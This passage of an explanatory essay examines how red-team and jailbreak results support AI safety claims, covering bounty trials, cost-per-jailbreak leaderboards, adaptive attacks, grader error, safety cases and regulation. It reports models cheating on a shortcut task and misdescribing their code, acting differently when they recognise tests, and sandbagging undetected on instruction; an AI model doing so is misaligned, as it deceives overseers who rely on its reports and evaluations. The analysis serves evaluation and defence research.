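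None of the testers' 113 reports met this standard, although nine answered more than six questions. Anthropic's headline figure of over 3,000 hours is conservative. Sharma and colleagues estimated 4,720 hours from usage logs, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, after calibrating the estimate against testers' own accounts. That averages about 26 hours per active tester, so the total is weak evidence of what one person could do with several hundred hours.

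Sharma and colleagues excluded one apparent universal jailbreak because it depended on a deployment error that let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. Excluding it is reasonable for a claim about the classifiers, but a claim about the whole product would have to count it.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a revised system. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) covers both trials in detail.

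| | Bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| System | Prototype | Revised version |
| Effect on ordinary requests | Refused about 44% | Raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points |
| Forbidden questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Participants | 183 active testers, by invitation | 339 people, open to the public |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Feedback | Usually one retry after a report | Automated grader throughout |
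| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

No participant got answers to all eight questions from the revised system in the first five days. Four did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal.

The revised system may have been weaker, since it blocked far fewer ordinary requests, but the two results don't establish this. If testers find a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, they will find none in about 28 percent of 4,720-hour trials. The demo also gave attackers faster feedback than they would get in normal use, and Anthropic didn't change the classifiers while it ran. In normal use, Anthropic could investigate people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

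*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports similar bounties for four later systems. In that paper, a weakness is high-risk if attackers can use it to get sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
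| One check on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage check | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

There is only slight evidence that the final version is stronger than its predecessor, the two-stage system. It had the lowest rate of high-risk weaknesses per attempt, after an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, but it also received the fewest attempts, 198,000. If it were as weak as the two-stage system and attempts were independent, testers would find at most one high-risk weakness in that many attempts about 48 percent of the time.

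Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether the system passed therefore depended on who attacked it and what software they had.

In these trials, the four universal jailbreaks for the first system took their finders an average of 27 hours, and the one for the second took 100 hours. These figures exclude the time spent by people who tried and failed, so they are not comparable with the thousands of hours that a whole group spent.

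### Expert hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own experts need to find jailbreaks. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system, using a publicly known weakness. Finding one in the second took more than seven hours and a new method, about 40 times the effort.

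This is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but it covers only two unnamed systems and one heavily defended subject. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, Davies (2025) contrasts the five hours attackers needed for biological misuse with the 10 minutes they needed for other harmful content. A developer that quotes only the biological figure could badly mislead readers about the rest of its product.

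AISI also found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, so buyers cannot assume that the most capable model is the hardest to break. The amount of work the developer had put into safeguards mattered more.

### Dollars per jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures effort in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 that an experienced tester chose. They tried these attacks on models from four companies, using forbidden requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

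To save money, the testers first tried each attack on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it worked on at least half of those, they ran the full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of the full set in any one area.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
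|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The gap between the two pairs is too large to result from the method alone. The dollar amounts are much less reliable. They cover the fees for using the models and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The $58 is the total spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found.

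FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an equivalent figure of $24 for cyberattacks with Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues also make a more careful estimate of $206, which allows for near-duplicate attacks and the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable. Their ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting they tried.

FAR.AI also writes in the announcement that $58 was enough for an attack that extracted harmful information in every area. The technical results don't support this, because an attack needed to work in only one area to count, and random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for either of the weaker models.

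The $14,000 figure relies on the same reasoning as the zero-failure bound, so it applies to an attacker who combines these techniques at random. An attacker with a better method could spend less.

Grading errors add another uncertainty. People checked 600 responses and found that the automated grader had wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the unsuccessful attacks and missed 23.6 percent of the successful ones. If those errors are spread evenly, an attack has to work on about 98 percent of requests to score 75 percent, so some attacks that should have counted as universal probably didn't. This makes little difference for the weaker models. For the stronger ones, people checked responses from earlier models by the same companies, and none of those responses was a successful jailbreak, so we can't tell from the check how often the grader would miss one.

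### Attackers who adapt

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers because running them at this scale would have cost too much. The large test that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed therefore used a fixed set of attacks, and there is strong evidence that such tests can make a defence look stronger than it is.

Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. Against two of the defences, a benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1 percent, while an adaptive attack exceeded 95 percent. In a separate contest with more than 500 participants, people broke every scenario, none of which the fixed attacks broke.

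The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand, so careless grading doesn't explain the difference. But they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how little would be enough. Their results are a reason to distrust a low success rate on old attacks, but they don't show whether an attacker would need an hour or a month to break a particular defence.

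Later cases fit the pattern. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request that testers made directly, but attacks succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every area. AISI built an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5, which AISI considered two of the strongest defences in use.

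### Why success rates are hard to compare

The security company Gray Swan runs public red-teaming contests and uses the attacks from them to test new models. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported the chance that a single attempt would break a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 2.9 percent for Astra and 6.2 percent for Neon.

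Small chances add up over many different attacks, just as they do when someone repeats one prompt. At 1 percent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63 percent

If each attempt has a 1.4 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 76 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At 5.7 percent per attempt, success is almost certain. But real attempts are not independent. Repeating a hopeless request may never work, while someone who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 100 tries. Success can also be uneven across attackers. In Gray Swan's contest, participants broke one group of 26 models in 2.8 percent of 5.7 million attempts, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded.

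The same behaviour can also produce very different success rates, depending on how a team counts and how good its grader is. Suppose again that each attempt works 1 percent of the time:

| What the team counts | Perfect grader | Grader that misses a quarter of breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 1% | 0.75% |
| Requests that worked at least once in 100 attempts | 63% | 53% |

False alarms distort results even more when a team counts a request as a failure if any one of many attempts succeeds. If a grader wrongly flags 2.3 percent of harmless responses, as FAR.AI's did, and its errors are independent, a model that never fails will appear to fail on 90 percent of requests after 100 attempts at each.

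Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and the prompts and grader measure that quantity accurately. They liken breaking the first condition to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one in a medical study, a flaw that a larger sample would not fix.

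Even figures from the same company can fail the first condition. The November 2026 contest on Gray Swan's tracker counts breaks per attempt, where an attempt is one message. Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard*, from a 2025 contest, counts breaks per chat, and a chat can contain many messages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 1.61 percent in the older contest therefore isn't comparable to a 1.61 percent in the newer one.

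MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, tries to avoid some of these problems by using the same graders and measuring how much a model's share of safe responses falls under attack. This helps isolate the attack's effect, but the fall alone can mislead. A model that drops from 40 to 30 percent safe responses falls by fewer percentage points than one that drops from 99 to 80, but it is much less safe both before and after the attack.

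### How quickly effort figures age

There is no standard rate at which effort figures go out of date, but several things can make one obsolete within months.

Estimates of attacker effort can go out of date. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, the next attacker can skip the search. AISI's ten-minute break relied on a weakness that was already public. Automated tools also replace human hours, as the experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage system showed. If software can do in an evening what took a person 100 hours, the older figure no longer describes the effort needed. Dollar figures change too, because they depend on what companies charge for their models. A tenfold fall in prices would turn $14,000 into $1,400 without any change in the safeguards.

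A model update can raise or lower the figure. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks from the expert's attacks fell from 10 to zero in biology, but stayed about the same or rose in the other four areas. The leading models also change quickly. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-July 2026, and by mid-November Gray Swan was reporting on GPT-6.2.

A result on how much effort attackers needed must come with a date, a model version and a description of the attackers' tools. The developer should repeat the test when it changes the model or the safeguards, and when a stronger attack tool appears, even if its own product hasn't changed. It should also give the testers the best AI tools available, since real attackers will use them.

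### When effort is the better measure

A tester who breaks a system in seven hours proves that seven hours can be enough for someone with that skill and access. If testers spend a thousand hours without breaking it, the result supports only a statement about what those testers failed to find, because the next attacker may have a better idea and succeed within a few hours.

The claim also depends on what counts as a break. In June 2026, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic still reported no universal jailbreak for its model Claude Mythos. Anthropic had classed a jailbreak that prompted a response from the US government as potentially "narrow, non-universal". Both statements can be true, but a reader who took "no universal jailbreak" to mean "no serious jailbreak" would have been wrong.

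Effort is usually more informative than coverage when the threat is a person with limited time and money. A full coverage grid doesn't show whether an attacker needs an afternoon or a year. Readers can compare an effort figure with what a plausible attacker could put in, and with the effort of using another model instead. The figure also indicates how much time the defender might have to notice the attack, since someone who needs 100 hours of attempts will probably trigger many alarms.

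Attacker effort is the wrong measure for accidents, such as when a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a sedative to a parent who wasn't trying to break anything. A large number of hours can also hide a gap in testing. If testers spent all 3,000 hours in English, the total is almost no evidence of how safe the system is in Swahili. A grid of what they tried would show that they never tested Swahili.

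Whether the required effort deters attackers also depends on what the target is worth to them. If an attack takes a week of expert work, that may be enough to keep a curious colleague from learning Anna's salary, but it won't stop a rival who stands to make millions from the unannounced business deal in the same mailbox.

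## Writing and judging the claim

A red-team exercise may produce a list of tested items, some failures, a record of hours and a few thousand graded responses. The team can use the procedure below to turn these into a safety claim. A reader can also use it to check someone else's claim, treating any missing answer as unknown.

1. Name the version and the conditions of use, including the safeguards around the model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, but Fable has extra protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. A jailbreak result for Fable therefore doesn't carry over to Mythos.
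2. State the denominator. In its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI mentions improving an earlier model's "coverage over universal jailbreaks" that automated red-teaming had found. The total here is the jailbreaks already found, so even full coverage would leave out the ones nobody has discovered.
3. Report what the tests exercised and name what they left out.
4. Give the effort and the grader's error rate. Effort includes the testers' skill, time, access and tools, and the rule for stopping. The error rate includes both missed failures and false alarms.
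5. Choose the strongest statement that the evidence earns: a weakness exists, the tests exercised these listed items, a stated effort found nothing, the failure rate is below a bound, or the failure cannot occur.
6. Say what would void the claim, such as a new model version, a new tool or a newly published attack.

A safety claim can also become outdated when people use a model differently. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model trained to work on long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and monitoring. The earlier results could still be correct for the tasks tested, but they weren't a good guide to much longer ones.

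The table gives the strongest claim for each kind of evidence, and a tempting claim that goes too far.

| Evidence | Strongest claim | Claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| One failure that others can reproduce | This version has this weakness. | The failure is common in real use. |
| A log that ties every test to a published list | The tests exercised these items, with these results. | The items that passed are safe. |
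| A high coverage score for neurons or internal concepts | The tests produced varied activity inside the model. | Few failures remain. |
| A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks | The system resisted this share of these attacks. | It will resist new attacks. |
| 500 hours by skilled testers who adapted their attacks and found nothing | These testers found no break with this access and time. | An attacker needs more than 500 hours. |
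| 10,000 clean tests drawn at random from real use | At most 0.03 percent of similar requests fail, with 95 percent confidence. | At most 0.03 percent of attacks succeed. |
| Two similar teams that found mostly different weaknesses | Many weaknesses probably remain. | Exactly this many remain. |
| A simple, verified program that controls the only way to send email | The system cannot send email that breaks the program's rule. | The model will not try to. |
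| "Experts tested it extensively" | Somebody tested it. | It is safe. |

Collecting several kinds of evidence makes a claim more informative but doesn't always justify a stronger kind of claim. For example, a team that has tested every cell of its coverage grid and spent 500 hours attacking the model still can't state a failure rate from that evidence.

### One set of results, written badly and well

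Suppose that the company behind Anna's email assistant tests version 2.4, fixes the leaks it finds and releases version 2.5. Its marketing department writes:

> World-class experts rigorously red-teamed our assistant. It resisted 99.6 percent of more than 5,000 attacks across every major category of privacy risk, and our experts found no critical vulnerabilities. You can trust it with your most confidential data.

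The engineers could write this from the same records:

> This claim covers version 2.5 of the assistant, used in English by one employee, with email, calendar and files connected and web access limited to 40 approved sites. We listed 240 ways in which it could disclose confidential data to a third party. We tested 212 of them, with 25 attempts each. Annex A names the 28 we did not test, which all involve calendar invitations. Version 2.4 leaked data in 21 of the 5,300 attempts, always through a web address. We then limited web access and repeated every attempt on version 2.5, and our automated grader found no leak. In a separate check, the grader missed 20 of 400 known leaks. Three testers with two years' experience also spent 40 hours each attacking version 2.5. They could use any software but could not see the model's internal activity. None found a method that worked in eight of ten new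 mailboxes. We did not test other languages, or secrets that someone could work out from several harmless facts. This claim lapses on 1 June 2027, or earlier if we change the model, connect a new tool or learn of an attack that works on a similar assistant.

The marketing department's 99.6 percent figure is accurate, but it describes version 2.4, which the company has replaced. The phrase "every major category" obscures the 28 untested items, and the word "critical" is vague.

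The engineers report which listed items they tested and what they failed to find with a stated amount of effort. They don't give a failure rate for ordinary use. The zero-failure formula would put that rate below 0.06 percent after 5,300 clean attempts, but the testers chose those attempts, and some of them had caused leaks until the company fixed them.

The limit on web access may support a stronger claim than any of the attacks do. The company can say that the assistant cannot open a site outside the approved list if a conventional program enforces the limit, engineers have verified it, and the assistant has no other route to the web.

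Few customers will read the long version. The company could put one sentence on its website, such as "In 120 hours, three testers found no reliable way to steal data from version 2.5", with a link to the rest.

### OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins its section on jailbreaks by stating the scope of the tests. OpenAI attacked the main model without the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in production, so the results measure only one layer of the defence.

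One test uses a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This helps check whether Astra resists attacks in general or has only learned one attacker's patterns.

In another test, the attackers read Astra's answers and adapt over several messages. OpenAI reports the results by attacker budget, which is the number of attempts allowed. Astra passes at a budget of n only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the n attempts. The budget is both a stopping rule and a measure of effort, so readers can look up the result for the number of attempts they expect an attacker to make.

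OpenAI concludes that Astra is its "most robust frontier model to date" across both tests. A comparison like this is easier to support than a claim that the model is safe, because all the models face the same attacks. But the fixed prompts favour Astra. OpenAI explains that they were meant to jailbreak earlier models, so it expected those models to score lower. The test with adaptive attackers is better evidence, because OpenAI kept those attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained against.

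The model resisted prompt injection hidden in outside content on 99.79 percent of queries, up from 96.23 percent, so failures fell from about one in 27 to one in 476. These results come from OpenAI's own automated attacker, and OpenAI uses the same approach to train its models, so it also matters how Astra does against outside attackers. OpenAI had Gray Swan run separate tests.

The card also contains useful warnings. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its main safety benchmark and tells readers that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Six days after publication, it added a note to the alignment section that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Later in September, it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the evaluation wrongly. That correction is a good reason to date any figure taken from a system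 card.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. The table of contents separates the evaluations OpenAI used to assess dangerous capabilities from "additional informational assessments", so readers can tell which results counted towards the decision. OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical, which require stronger safeguards.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main conclusions. Both models meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology and chemistry. Astra also meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement, but Sol does not.

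The conclusion about Sol is a claim of absence, so it depends on how hard the testers tried to bring the ability out.

OpenAI also found that both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Anyone quoting a jailbreak figure for GPT-6.2 should check whether it was measured before or after that change. OpenAI describes the safeguards as its "strongest safeguards yet", but they could be stronger than its earlier ones and still not be strong enough.

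### Anthropic's system cards and risk report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is a claim that a search found nothing, so readers need to know what "critical" means and how much effort went into the search.

Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos 5.2 had crossed the company's second threshold for biological risk. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a trial in which people used the model on difficult research tasks. In one task, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos 5.2 often misjudged how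 new an idea was.

Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants Anthropic to say what result would have changed its mind. That is a fair request. If a feasibility score of 4 would have been enough, the next model could easily cross the threshold, whereas a required score of 8 would leave a wide margin. Experts may have good reasons not to rely on a single number, but they can still describe in advance what kind of result would count as crossing the threshold.

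Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is closer to a safety case. Part of it concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic divides its argument into eight numbered claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that "Threat modeling is sufficient". A reader who finds a danger missing from Anthropic's list would challenge the second of these.

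Anthropic also claims that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training process itself and an assessment of the finished models. Each claim has a weaker conclusion, either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Several weak reasons can together make a strong case, but only if a single flaw wouldn't undermine them all. For example, if earlier and current models both behaved well because they recognised the tests, that would weaken two of the four reasons at once. Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

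### Safety cases as an aspiration

British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965. The idea gained support for the most capable AI models in 2024, when *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues) proposed it for both company rules and government regulation. *Safety Cases* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues) made a similar proposal for AISI. AISI researchers also wrote templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks.

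Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise this work from the viewpoint of safety engineering. They point out that the cyberattack template links one claim, that the system poses no risk of a new kind of attack, directly to the evidence without an argument connecting them. When testers fail to make a model attack a network, someone still has to argue that they would have found the ability if it existed. That argument should include an account of what the tests covered and left out.

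Feakins and colleagues object mainly to justifying a release largely by testing the finished model. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout development, they write, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Engineers also test engines, for example by simulating collisions with birds, but testing is one step among many. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to start with the hazards, shape the design and training, and continue until the system goes out of use.

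OpenAI has since moved some way in this direction. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It sets out early guidelines for technical safeguards, operating practices and investigating misalignment incidents. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

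That concession is reasonable, because nobody has a complete set of requirements for a general-purpose model. Feakins and colleagues also warn against "paper safety", in which a document serves only to approve what a company has already decided. Calling an incomplete argument a safety case would make that problem worse.

OpenAI's guidelines answer part of the criticism because they apply during training, before there is a finished model to test. But Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting the argument into a separate case for each stage, because choices made in training affect what can go wrong later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes protections from research through internal use to public release. A safety case would also have to connect these stages, for example by showing how a problem found in training led to a new test before release.

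Some critics doubt that safety cases are worth the effort. Feakins and colleagues discuss the view of the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. A developer can reduce the risk of bad reasoning by also publishing the evidence against its conclusion and listing the tests it didn't run.

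### Models that recognise a test

Coverage figures measure what testers tried, so they can't show whether the model behaved as it would in real use. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic measured evaluation awareness by reading the model's internal activity during automated behaviour tests. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice.

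| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

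A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat by taking a shortcut, with and without an opening sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent but hardly changed Fable 5.1's, which went from 57 to 53 percent.

The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Few tests announce themselves so openly, so the drop may be much smaller when a model has to guess. But Fable 5.2 may also have guessed correctly in some runs without the sentence. Suppose it suspected a test in half of them and cheated in 7 percent of those. To reach 34 percent overall, it must have cheated in 61 percent of the rest:

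(0.5 × 7%) + (0.5 × 61%) = 34%

The rate in real use could then be far higher than either published figure. More tests of the same kind would make the result look more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test when a good score would reveal a dangerous ability. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to, could do this without its monitors detecting it. That doesn't show that Astra does so uninstructed, but it makes a failed test weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability.

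Testers can run the same task with and without an obvious sign that it is a test, and report both results. If the results are very different, the team should say so and base the claim on the worse one. Testers can also use tasks from real work, which are probably harder to tell from ordinary use than invented ones, though a model may still detect that they are simulated. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor.

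### Graders that miss failures

Even a small grading error can change a conclusion. Suppose a company promises that its chatbot gives harmful answers to less than 1 percent of ordinary requests. The company tests the chatbot on 10,000 randomly chosen requests, and its grader flags 83 harmful answers. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is just under 1 percent, so the company reports that it kept its promise.

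Then it finds that the grader misses 5 percent of harmful answers. Correcting for this raises the count from 83 to about 87 (83 ÷ 0.95) and the upper bound to about 1.05 percent. The evidence no longer supports the promise, although the chatbot hasn't changed.

The same miss rate does much more damage when a test requires several failures in a row. Suppose an attack counts as a universal jailbreak only if the grader finds harmful answers to all 20 forbidden questions. For an attack that really works on all 20, the chance that the grader recognises every answer is

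0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 36 percent

The team would therefore overlook nearly two out of three such attacks, assuming the grader's errors are independent.

To measure a low miss rate, it is better to give the grader several hundred answers already known to be harmful than to check a random sample of the answers it passed. In the chatbot example, only about four of the 9,917 passed answers are harmful, so a person who reads 200 of them will probably find none. If the grader misses 20 of 400 known harmful answers, the miss rate is 5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 3 to 8 percent. The known harmful answers should resemble the ones in the real test, because a grader that flags an obvious bomb recipe may miss a subtle one.

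An average error rate also doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose a grader checks 1,000 harmful answers, 950 in English and 50 in Swahili, and misses 30 of the English ones and 20 of the Swahili ones. Its overall miss rate is 5 percent, but its miss rate in Swahili is 40 percent.

People make grading mistakes too. When peralice first skimmed the runs in which the grader had flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, the flags looked like bugs in the grader. A closer look showed that Fable's descriptions of its solutions didn't match the code. A person who checks a grader should therefore look at what the model did rather than rely on the model's account of it.

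### What laws and standards require

Developers of the most capable models must now by law describe their safety testing. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Neither the Act nor the Code requires a coverage statement that gives a list of items, the share tested and the items left out.

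The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing. Developers can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under the code, a developer has to report why it considers each model's risks acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This requirement closely matches the last step of the procedure above. A developer could meet it with a good coverage statement, but the code doesn't prescribe the form of the argument.

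SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a careless safety claim can be a legal problem. But a developer can summarise its results without giving a denominator for what it tested.

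OpenAI names ISO 42001 among the standards that inform its framework. That standard covers how an organisation manages its AI work, so a buyer can't tell from a certificate which tests a particular model passed. The general software testing standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, is more useful for writing a coverage statement because it defines coverage items and gives ways to calculate the share that tests have exercised. The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers testing AI systems specifically.

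Singapore has a voluntary starter kit for testing applications built on language models. Its 2025 draft concentrated on four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to hostile prompts. These are a sensible start to a company's list of risks, but the company still has to work out what each one means for its own product, as the tester did for Anna's assistant.

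Buyers can ask for more without waiting for regulators to do so. For example, a hospital that wants a chatbot for patients can require in its contract a list of the tested items, the number of attempts at each, the items left out and the grader's error rate. It can also require new tests before the supplier changes the model, because patients could otherwise be using a version that the supplier hasn't tested.
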